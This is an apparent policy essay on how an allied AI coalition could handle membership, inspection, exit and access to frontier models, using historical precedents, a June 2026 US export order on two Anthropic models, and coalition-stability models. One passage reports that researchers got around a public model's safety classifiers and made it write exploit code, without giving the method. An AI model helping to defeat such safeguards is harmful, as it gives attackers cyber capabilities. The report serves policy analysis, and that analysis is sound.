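| F-35 and Turkey | The US government | Its factories and engineering experience | Its aircraft and future contracts |
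| Galileo and Britain | The EU, under its existing rules | The open signal | The secure signal and sensitive contracts |

CERN is the most open of the four. Its founding convention of 1953 rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Members pay according to national income, and Germany pays about a fifth, but each member has one vote. Members must vote unanimously to admit a new one.

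Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, but its institutes had helped build the experiments. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, which affected about 500 scientists. CERN kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Excluding Russia took more than two and a half years. That delay did little harm in particle physics, but an AI project could train several generations of models in that time.

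Urenco uses centrifuges to enrich uranium, which can fuel power stations or, at higher enrichment, nuclear weapons. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop the centrifuges together. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies share the rest. The three governments supervise it through a committee that must decide unanimously, so each can block a transfer of the technology. Urenco has run a plant in New Mexico since 2010, but the centrifuges arrive as "black boxes", so the United States gets the enriched uranium without learning how to make the machines.

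Something similar could work for AI if a country ran a model on sealed hardware. But Urenco's secrets had leaked decades before the plant opened. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan still had to build and run thousands of precise machines, which took years, whereas a government that stole model weights could use them as soon as it had enough chips.

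The F-35 programme sorted its partners by how much they paid towards development. Britain, the only partner in the highest tier below the United States, contributed about $2 billion. Turkey, in the third tier, contributed $175 million, planned to buy 100 aircraft and made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts.

In July 2019, Turkey received a Russian air defence system, the S-400. American officials feared that the system's radar could help Russia learn to detect the F-35, and they removed Turkey from the F-35 programme within a week. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion, but its first aircraft never left the United States. The other partners later signed a new agreement without Turkey.

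Turkey's role as a parts supplier delayed its removal but did not prevent it. The Pentagon kept buying Turkish parts until it found other suppliers, and estimated that switching would cost $500–600 million. A country that supplies AI chips or chipmaking machines would be much harder to replace, at least for a few years, but it would be unwise to treat that role as permanent protection.

Britain put about £1.2 billion into Galileo while it was an EU member, and British companies built important parts of the satellites. Galileo has an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one for governments and armed forces. Before Brexit, Britain took part in adopting EU rules that limited non-members' access to the encrypted signal and barred their companies from the most sensitive work. When Britain left, the EU applied those rules to it. The two sides could have negotiated access to the signal, but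 Britain also wanted a role in the sensitive work. Talks failed in 2018, and Britain got no refund. It planned its own system, estimated to cost £3–5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020.

Britain left the EU for reasons unrelated to satellites, and nobody accused it of leaking secrets. An AI agreement attached to a larger alliance could likewise lose a member that leaves the alliance for reasons unrelated to AI, so each member should read the rules for outsiders as rules that might one day apply to it.

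### The clauses an AI agreement would need

Requiring a unanimous vote to admit new members protects existing ones, but unanimity becomes harder to reach as the group grows. If each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting, a candidate gets in 63% of the time with nine members (0.95⁹) and 26% of the time with 26, the number in Pax Silica. A two-thirds vote would almost always admit the candidate. A sensible compromise would require a two-thirds vote for members that only supply materials or use models, and a unanimous vote for those that would hold model weights. Requiring a new vote before a member moves up a level would also stop a country from turning a harmless first membership into access to the most dangerous technology.

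*Contributions.* CERN's formula is simple and looks fair, but it would make the United States by far the largest payer. On recent figures, the United States produces about 60% of the combined economic output of MacAskill's nine proposed founders. The formula also gives no credit for contributions that money can't quickly replace, such as ASML's machines. An independent body could value members' chips, electricity and machines, and update the values each year because a supplier's importance can fall, as Turkey's case shows. CERN also shows that votes don't have to be proportional to payments.

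*Inspection.* Inspectors should come from countries other than the host and be able to visit data centres at short notice. They would count the chips, check who was using them and look for unauthorised copies of the weights. To avoid a repeat of the S-400 dispute, the agreement should also list in advance the foreign equipment that members may not connect to shared systems or place near them, such as Chinese networking hardware. A government would then know the consequences before it bought anything. The United States would be the host most in need of inspection, but it has usually been more willing to inspect others than to open its own secret facilities.

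A security breach may need a response within hours, so one designated official should be able to suspend a member's access for a short time. The suspension would lapse unless the other members voted to confirm it. A suspended country should still get warnings about dangerous behaviour in models it is already running, since withholding them would endanger everyone. Its hospitals and other public services would also need time to find a replacement for the models they use.

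These rules would do little against the country that hosts the data centres, just as Turkey couldn't have suspended the United States from the F-35 programme. The treaty should therefore say that a vote to suspend the host releases the other members from their promises to supply it with chips and machines.

*Rights after exit.* Model weights are the hardest part of deciding what a departing member may keep. An F-35 soon becomes unusable without spare parts and software support, but a model works just as well after its owner leaves the coalition. A treaty could require the departing member to delete its copy, but the other members couldn't be sure that it had, because even a very large model can fit on one ordinary disk.

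The safest course is to decide before anyone joins who will ever hold a readable copy of the model weights. Most members could use the models through sealed or remote systems, as the United States uses Urenco's centrifuges. A country that did hold weights could keep the versions it had when it left, but it would still have to guard them and not pass them on. A 1978 American law, passed after India's nuclear test, is a precedent for such lasting duties. It required inspections of exported nuclear material for as long as the recipient had it, and let the United States demand the material back if the recipient tested a nuclear device. The members of an AI agreement could copy the lasting inspections, but demanding the return of a file would achieve little because the country could keep a copy.

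When a country left, its engineers would take their know-how with them, though the agreement could bind individual researchers to secrecy about dangerous methods. If the project published its safety research, as CERN publishes its physics, former members could at least use that research to run their old models carefully.

A departing country would also want its money back. Owning shares may not secure access to what a project produces. In the 1970s, Iran took an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a French-led uranium enrichment company, and lent $1 billion to build the plant. After the 1979 revolution, Iran kept its stake and eventually recovered the loan, but never received any enriched uranium. An AI treaty should settle separately who keeps the profits, who can use the models and who gets a refund for unused hardware.

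A country that had decided to leave could use its notice period to collect every new model. At CERN, that period lasts between one and two years, because a member leaves at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. At their recent rate of growth, the leading AI clusters would become between 2.5 and six times as powerful in that time. The agreement could require a departing country's payments and inspections to continue through the notice period, but end its access to new weights on the first day.

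## Who decides which allies may use the most capable models?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to provide two models to any foreigner without a licence. The department lifted the restriction after eighteen days, but whether the department had the power to impose it is still unsettled. No treaty protected Anthropic's foreign customers. A treaty could give its members notice before they lose access to a model.

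### From the spring of 2026 to the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It gave access to about 50 selected organisations and on 2 June announced an expansion to about 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. By June, this programme, Project Glasswing, included partners outside the United States. Anthropic had decided to admit them, and no agreement between governments entitled them to the model.

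On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging, as IAPP recounts. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the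 Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his order on Friday 12 June. The order required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

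Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list, which it described as US organisations, and to their foreign employees. A German engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5, while Germany's cyber-defence agency could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

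The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government more early access for testing. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure "alignment" with American interests. The law no longer kept allies from using Mythos 5, the more powerful version, but Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could have it.

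### Is answering a question an export?

American export rules cover more than sending goods abroad. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the June order applied to four kinds of transaction:

- sending the model out of the United States (export);
- sending it from one foreign country to another (re-export);
- passing it on within one foreign country (in-country transfer);
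- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export").

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. A 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS, the department's export-control agency, tell a company by letter that it needs a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. These "is informed" letters take effect without public consultation, and BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

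The order was new because most customers use the models remotely and never receive a copy. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote use of software is not an export when the provider transfers no technology or source code, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

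The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the clearest target for export controls, since they are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary customers. He also suggests that a wider order could be justified by counting a model's answer as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make, for example, software for cyberattacks. That might cover some answers, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from using a model to summarise a contract, unless Anthropic's filters are so weak that nobody can separate the two uses.

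The government could also point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The worldwide scope is even harder to defend, because the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied it to every country.

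No court ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, claiming that the government had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. A future secretary could therefore send a similar letter. A company that thought it unlawful would probably still obey, because Lutnick's letter threatened criminal penalties and a lawsuit can take far longer than eighteen days.

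### How the allies reacted

The order also affected people who had never dealt with Anthropic. Many companies build AI models into their own products, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that these companies might also have to block foreign users. A Dutch bank, for example, could have lost access to part of an American accounting program without knowing that the program used Fable 5.

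Politicians and other prominent people in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described the shutdown as a "wake-up call", according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Euronews. They called access to frontier models critical infrastructure. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory". Some also called for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known about their dependence on American technology but had never really felt it.

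The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed, which is understandable because the immediate damage was limited. Most users could switch to an older model. Axios reported that the loss of Mythos 5 had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but the model had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it.

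Leicht thinks officials issued the order to deal with a domestic security problem, and used export controls because these were the strongest tool they had at short notice. He thinks the effect on allies was not a goal and that officials didn't seriously consider it. If he is right, the allies could not have prevented the shutdown by being better partners, because they had done nothing to cause it and had no concession to offer that would have fixed Fable 5.

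### The trusted-partner system

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary system for releasing models with advanced hacking abilities. It is meant to work in stages:

1. A developer submits a new model, and officials compare its abilities with a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
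3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government work together to select "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The Commerce Department's letter still imposed one under other laws, so developers may feel they have little choice about joining the voluntary system. On 26 June, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who those partners were. The developer called this a short-term step.

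It is not publicly known whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and the order has no criteria for selecting partners. It tells American agencies to help certain organisations get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but the examples in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* are state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The responsible agencies had 60 days, until the start of August, to design the system. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not released it to the public. He also asks whether the system prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. The headline of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests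 that American companies know little more.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that an intelligence agency, the NSA, will help decide which outside organisations get the most capable models early, using a standard that the public can't see. The secrecy has a purpose, since a published benchmark would tell hackers which attacks the government can detect. But allies have another reason to worry, because the NSA also spies on foreign computer systems and may not always want foreign organisations to find and fix every weakness in them. Allies would be more reassured if a civilian agency with an allied representative decided which foreign organisations qualify.

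### Britain's early access

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. It examined Fable 5's safeguards with American officials and private testers in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access agreements are most useful when they allow testing at this stage, because the developer still has time to fix any problems the institute reports.

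In late September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this decision. Trump's spokespeople and the two companies did not immediately comment on the reversal.

The reported September decision was a request, and no licence requirement has been made public. The request could still be effective, because a developer that had seen two models become unavailable in June would have good reason to comply. If the institute had received Fable 5 only on its release date, it would have had three days with the model before Anthropic switched it off.

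The reversal allows American companies to share models with Britain but does not oblige them to. It also doesn't settle the position of other allies. Canada, Japan or Germany might receive the same permission if they asked, or Washington might treat Britain as an exception because it is a close partner. Britain would be safer with a written agreement specifying how early its testers receive a model, how they must protect it, and who can suspend the arrangement.

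### Four ways for an ally to have a model

Allies could try to protect themselves by changing how they access a model. They could use it remotely, have a copy in a national data centre, place the weights in escrow, or own the model jointly with Americans. In escrow, a trustee keeps a locked copy and releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as a long interruption of service.

Imagine that Britain had each of these arrangements for Fable 5 when the June order arrived.

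| Form of access | Would it have kept running? | Would British use have been lawful under American rules? | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use | No | No, on the government's reading | Misuse and distillation, but no copy of the weights abroad |
| Copy in Britain, run by an American company | No, the company would have had to stop it | No, on the government's reading | Theft from another site |
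| Copy in Britain, run by the British government | Yes | Probably, for the original user and purpose | Theft, and nobody in the United States could switch it off |
| Escrow | Only after release, and with chips ready | Only if the US had approved the release in advance | Theft of the stored copy and its key |
| Co-ownership | Only on machines that Britain controlled | Not without a licence or an exemption | More staff and sites, and exposure during training |

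*Remote use* is the safest arrangement for the developer, but it leaves the ally in the weakest position. Even if BIS was wrong to call remote use an export, British users would still have had no access to the model.

A copy of a model in a British data centre protects Britain from an American cut-off only if Britain also controls the machines and holds a readable version of the weights. If Anthropic operated the site and kept the encryption keys, it would have to shut down the copy to obey an American order to end access. OpenAI's models already run in the United Arab Emirates, but this alone doesn't protect the Emirates from a cut-off.

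If the British government had run the copy itself, officials could have kept using the model throughout June. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, and continuing to run a copy received earlier is not obviously an export or a transfer. A similar letter to the British operator could still have restricted three other activities. Sending the weights to Canada would be a re-export, and passing them to a new user in Britain would be an in-country transfer. Letting a French engineer in London work directly on the weights would be a "deemed re-export", the version of the deemed-export rule that applies outside the United States. Britain could ignore such a letter, but it would risk losing its next model.

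The British copy would also have kept the flaw that caused the dispute. The order covered any transfer of the model, so Anthropic might have needed a licence to send a corrected version. Until the fix arrived, anyone with access to the British system could have used Amazon's technique. This would hardly have mattered if Anthropic was right, but if Sacks was right, Britain would have been running an unrepaired cyber weapon. A government that insists on a local copy needs engineers who can repair or switch off a dangerous model without help.

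American policy has not always opposed allies holding copies of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew, would have let companies based in close allied countries receive controlled weights without a licence if they kept them in a facility with specified security, according to Perkins Coie.

*Escrow* seems like a good compromise because it protects the ally against losing service without giving it a usable copy in normal times. If the trustee had to release the weights after seven days without service, Britain would have received Fable 5 on 19 June and used it for eleven days before the order ended. With a thirty-day waiting period, the order would have ended before the trustee released the weights.

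A trustee who received new models once a month would also probably not have had Fable 5, which was three days old when the order came. The older models in escrow would have been of little help, since Anthropic never stopped offering them. Escrow would be far more useful in a long cut-off that covered all of a company's models. Even then, Britain would have to pay to keep enough chips in reserve to run them.

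Access to the stored model depends on who holds the encryption key as well as who holds the copy. American rules generally don't treat sending strongly encrypted technology as an export, but they require permission to hand over the key when this would release the contents. An American trustee without it would have to refuse. A British trustee could physically release the model, but this would be lawful under American rules only if an existing licence covered it. Splitting the key among several countries, as in MacAskill's plan for a joint project, would stop one trustee from acting alone, but the release would still need a licence.

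Co-ownership does not guarantee an ally access to a model under American export rules. The rules define a "foreign person" to include entities not incorporated in the United States, such as foreign governments and international organisations. If Britain owned a third of an American company, it could vote at shareholder meetings but might still need a licence to use the company's model. An international organisation modelled on Intelsat would also be a foreign person, so it might need permission to receive its own model from its American contractor unless Congress or a treaty exempted it.

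A jointly owned model trained in Britain would be less exposed to an order like Lutnick's, because the weights would already be under British control. But the project would still depend on American chips, and perhaps on American software that other export rules cover. Co-ownership brings the greatest security risk of the four, because researchers from several countries would work with weights that must stay readable during training. Co-ownership helps most when the owners can take part in the decision to restrict a model, which owning shares alone doesn't guarantee.

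### Should Washington keep its discretion?

Supporters of American discretion can point to the need for speed. If officials learn that anyone can turn a public model into a tool for cyberattacks, each day spent consulting allies gives attackers more time. The evidence may be too secret to share with allies, and an account in a friendly country may belong to a hostile intelligence service. The government whose companies build the models is also best placed to make those companies fix them.

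The June order is a poor example of this because it restricted access by nationality. An American criminal could legally have used Fable 5 while a British hospital could not, although both soon lost access because checking passports was difficult in practice. Foreigners could use Kimi K2.7 throughout, so if Anthropic's tests were accurate, barring them from Fable 5 did not deny them the ability that worried officials. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

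Officials can reply that they had no better legal tool and that the company had refused to act. That reply supports giving the government a domestic power to suspend a dangerous model for everyone, with published standards. Days earlier, Amodei had called for a similar power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

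Discretion also gives Washington leverage. It can offer the best models to allies that protect them and withhold them from allies that let them leak. But if access can disappear for reasons unconnected with an ally's conduct, the ally gains less from good conduct and has more reason to spend money on substitutes. Rozenshtein notes that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. That concern gives allies some protection for as long as the industry needs foreign customers.

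The first argument for guaranteeing allies access is that some users can't switch systems quickly. A power company that relies on a model to detect intrusions is vulnerable if it loses access, and attackers can time an attack for that moment. The United States would suffer too, because American companies share software, suppliers and networks with allied ones. For example, a security flaw that a Dutch port fails to fix can delay American cargo.

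However, any sensible guarantee of access would need a safety exception, so that a developer didn't have to keep offering a model that had become dangerous. If Washington alone decided when the exception applied, the allies' access would still depend largely on Washington. If every ally had to agree, one slow or careless government could keep a dangerous model in use.

A narrower guarantee would avoid much of this difficulty. The United States could promise to treat allied users like comparable American ones and to explain any restriction to allied security agencies within a few days. Each restriction would lapse after two weeks unless officials presented evidence for renewing it. Older models would stay available unless they had the same fault.

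These terms would have required the United States to do little differently in June. Equal treatment would have meant blocking Americans as well, as happened in practice. The two-week limit would have forced a review on 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the order anyway. The main difference would have been that allied power companies, banks and cyber-defence agencies could have qualified alongside American ones for the exemption he made that day.

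An administration could break a promise like this as easily as make one. A law would be harder to ignore, and the Remote Access Security Act, which was still before Congress at the end of June, is an obvious place to put these conditions. If Congress gives the Commerce Department power over remote use, it could attach them to that power and let American developers and their foreign customers enforce them in court. Until Congress does so, allies have one more reason to keep open models running on their own machines, and they should practise switching to them.

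## Would the members stay together as the lead grew more valuable?

American promises about access to models last only as long as the US government wants to keep them, and the same could be true of a promise to stay in a joint project. The risk of the leading member leaving would be greatest shortly before the project succeeded, when it might have learned enough from its partners to finish alone.

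### When is a coalition stable?

Economists test whether a group will hold together by asking whether anyone would gain by changing sides. An early version of the test comes from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues' *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), which studies a cartel of firms that set a high price while other firms stay outside. Suppose the coalition has k members, each member receives M(k), and each outsider receives O(k). The coalition is stable if two conditions hold:

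M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)

O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

The first condition means no member gains by leaving. A member that left would be outside a coalition of k − 1 members, so it compares its present income with O(k − 1). The second condition means no outsider gains by joining and becoming one of k + 1 members.

Cartel members keep the price up by producing less, while outsiders sell as much as they like at the same price, so outsiders always earn more. Even so, d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that some stable cartel exists whenever the number of firms is finite, because a firm that leaves lowers the price and so reduces what it can earn outside. The stable cartel may be very small. In their worked example it has three members, no matter how many more firms the industry has.

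In the early 1990s the economist Scott Barrett applied the same test to countries that sign environmental treaties. The UN's food agency, FAO, gives an example with ten identical countries, each of which pays to cut its own pollution while all ten benefit. Under a treaty with three members, each member gets a net benefit of 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. A member that left would still get 4,600, so it gains nothing by leaving. A fourth country would drop from 6,200 to 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would get 20,000, but any one of them would do better by leaving.

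How many countries can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that full cooperation can fail with three countries on some problems and hold with 200 on others. But FAO reports that in another version of the model, a large group of countries stays together only when cooperation adds very little to what they would have done anyway.

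Members of an AI coalition can keep outsiders from using frontier AI, which isn't possible with clean air. Small countries would therefore have less reason to leave an AI coalition and more reason to join one, though they would need the members' consent. Both models assume equal members, but the members of an AI coalition would be far from equal. The cartel model also rules out payments between members. In a US-led project, stability would depend mostly on whether one very large member stayed, and the others could offer it a better deal.

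### The leading member's choice

Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI first is worth 100 and that the leading member would receive 52% of this, the American share of equity in MacAskill's plan. If the joint project has an 80% chance of success, staying is worth 41.6 to the leader (0.52 × 0.8 × 100). If the leader would have a 35% chance alone at first, leaving would be worth 35, so it stays.

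Shared research then raises the leader's chance of succeeding alone to 70%. Leaving is now worth 70, so the leader stays only if leaving would cost it at least 28.4. In general, it stays if

s × p × V ≥ q × V − c

where s is its share, p the joint project's chance of success, V the prize, q its own chance alone, and c the cost of leaving. If leaving costs nothing, the leader goes as soon as its own chance passes 41.6%, only a little above where it started.

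| Situation | Value of staying | Value of leaving, before any penalty | Penalty needed to keep the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first, with a 35% chance alone | 41.6 | 35 | None |
| After shared research, with a 70% chance alone | 41.6 | 70 | 28.4 |
| The same, but its share rises to 70% | 56 | 70 | 14 |
| The same, but its share rises to 87.5% | 70 | 70 | None |
| The same, but the prize is worth 1,000 | 416 | 700 | 284 |
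| The same, but it loses 100 if its project fails and a rival wins | 21.6 | 40 | 18.4 |
| The same, but its partners can cut its chance alone to 40% | 41.6 | 40 | None |

The last six rows start from the position after shared research. A larger share could persuade the leader to stay, but if it took 87.5%, the other members would together expect only 10 of the project's 80. They might accept that if they would otherwise get nothing. The leader could then ask for a larger share each time its own prospects improved.

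As the prize grows, a fixed penalty eventually stops keeping the leader in the coalition. A trade sanction that costs the leader 30 is enough when the prize is 100 but far too small when it is 1,000. Lowering the leader's chance of succeeding alone works at any size of prize, because it reduces the value of leaving in proportion to the prize. Partners should therefore care more about what the leader needs from them than about fixed penalties.

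Fear of a rival holds the coalition together much better at the beginning than later. If the leader would lose 100 whenever its project failed and a rival won, going alone with a 35% chance of success would have an expected value of −30, compared with 21.6 for staying. Once the leader's own chance reaches 70%, the joint project is only ten percentage points more likely to succeed. The leader would then have to value defeat at −284, a loss nearly three times the size of the prize, for fear alone to keep it in the coalition.

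The leader may also want something that it can't get alone. In the 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network without partners. According to Forethought, COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed, and investors had offered it more than the $200 million it wanted to raise. But imposing a system on other countries would have undermined American aims in the Cold War. In the example, the leader would stay even without a penalty for leaving if acting alone reduced the value of success from 100 to less than about 59. An American government that cared about legitimacy might see AGI this way, but one that mainly wanted military superiority probably would not.

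This model treats a country as one person making one decision, when a president, Congress and several companies might disagree. It also assumes that members can divide the prize like money. Control is harder to divide, and a country with a majority of the votes might already have most of what it wanted. Finally, the model leaves out the possibility that a solo project would be more dangerous, since the leader would have less time for safety work if its former partners became competitors.

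Partners would also foresee this problem, and could hold back their best research to keep the leader's chance of building AGI alone at 35%. If this cut the joint project's chance from 80% to 70%, staying would still be worth 36.4 to the leader, just enough to keep it in the coalition. The coalition would survive, but it would be less likely to build AGI than one whose members trusted each other.

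### The atomic partnership of 1943

The closest historical case is the British and American partnership that built the atomic bomb. In 1941 British research was ahead in important respects. President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, but the British were slow to reply and worried about American security, and the two programmes stayed separate. By the time Britain joined, the Americans were paying for most of the work and building the large plants.

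Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Two clauses in Atomic Archive's text of the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) later hurt Britain. One called for scientists working on the same problems to share their research fully, but required special arrangements for exchanges about large plants. The other let the American president decide what commercial use Britain could make of atomic energy after the war.

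In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a secret note that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. Within a year Roosevelt had died, Churchill had lost an election, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the note. Someone had apparently filed it with naval papers, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project, referred to guns or boilers.

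President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers promised "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but by the following April they disagreed about what it meant. Britain wanted American help with the plutonium-producing reactors it planned to build. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to the results. The State Department official Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, records American worries that Britain would be exposed in a future war and that a new agreement might disrupt United Nations talks on controlling atomic weapons.

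Congress then made cooperation illegal through a law that Truman signed in August 1946. Officials could not exchange information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. An American who passed on secret data to give a foreign country an advantage could go to prison for 20 years. A later international agreement could override these rules, but only with the approval of the Senate or Congress, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946). The Quebec Agreement had no such approval, and the responsible congressional committee did not learn of the secret agreement until May 1947.

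American officials had refused to share plant designs months before the law passed, so the law was not the only cause of the break. The partners' common aim had been to get a bomb during the war. Once they had one, the United States needed Britain much less, and Britain's rights depended on vague phrases and secret papers.

Britain still had some leverage through uranium. From July 1946 it received half of all new ore, which was more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened negotiations 16 months later. In January 1948 Britain accepted the end of the Quebec Agreement, giving up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and the Americans got most of the ore. In return Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, but Arneson notes that the 1946 law kept these narrower than Britain wanted.

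Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, but this did not restore the partnership. The United States tested a hydrogen device a month later. The two countries returned to broad cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. On 2 July that year, U.S. Congress (1958) changed the law to let the president transfer weapon parts and nuclear material, but it reserved parts of the bombs themselves for nations that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

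The two governments signed a new agreement the next day. Eisenhower (1958), in *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom*, mentions Britain's progress and its contribution to common defence, and approves the transfer of a submarine reactor with fuel for ten years. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan explains in UK Parliament's *United Kingdom and USA atomic energy* that the agreement still had to conform to American law, which did not allow the transfer of complete weapons.

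Britain's success with its own weapons clearly helped, because American law made it a condition. But having a bomb was not enough, since nearly six years passed between the first British test and the agreement. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, which made the United States more anxious about its defences and its allies. According to a history in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, the administration also wanted closer ties with allies while it pursued talks on a test ban. British officials told the scholar John Baylis that many American scientists, officials and politicians thought the 1946 law was a mistake and worked with them to undo it.

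An ally shut out of an AI project could try to do what Britain did, building its own and then asking to be let back in, but it would have much less time. Britain needed twelve years to regain full nuclear cooperation, and its first bomb was valuable even though it came seven years after the American one. An AI model seven years behind the leader's would be of little use in bargaining. British scientists had also brought knowledge home from the wartime laboratories. If AI systems did most of the research in a future project, departing scientists might understand less about how the newest models worked.

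Allies today have one advantage that Britain lacked. The United States found uranium elsewhere, partly with British help, but it has no quick replacement for the Dutch machines that print advanced chips.

### What could hold a leader?

International agreements have no outside enforcer. FAO notes that a country can complain to the International Court of Justice, but cannot make the offender defend itself or accept a punishment. Partners would need their own leverage, and at present they have little. Leicht thinks no other country is close enough in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). When Britain sought an exemption from the June 2026 order, a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic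 AI ban*.

Partners could gain more leverage by designing a joint project carefully. How much it helped would depend on how soon the leader felt it.

| Means of pressure | When the leader would feel it | Fast enough if AGI research takes off within months? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding chipmaking machines | Probably after a year or more | No |
| Withholding finished chips | After weeks or months | Partly |
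| Closing data centres on partners' soil | Within hours | Yes, if the partners control the sites |
| Recalling staff | Within days | Only while people do most of the research |
| Stopping payments | At the next instalment | Only while the project still needs outside money |
| Treaty penalties | After months or years | No |
| American law | Within days or weeks, if a court acts | Possibly |

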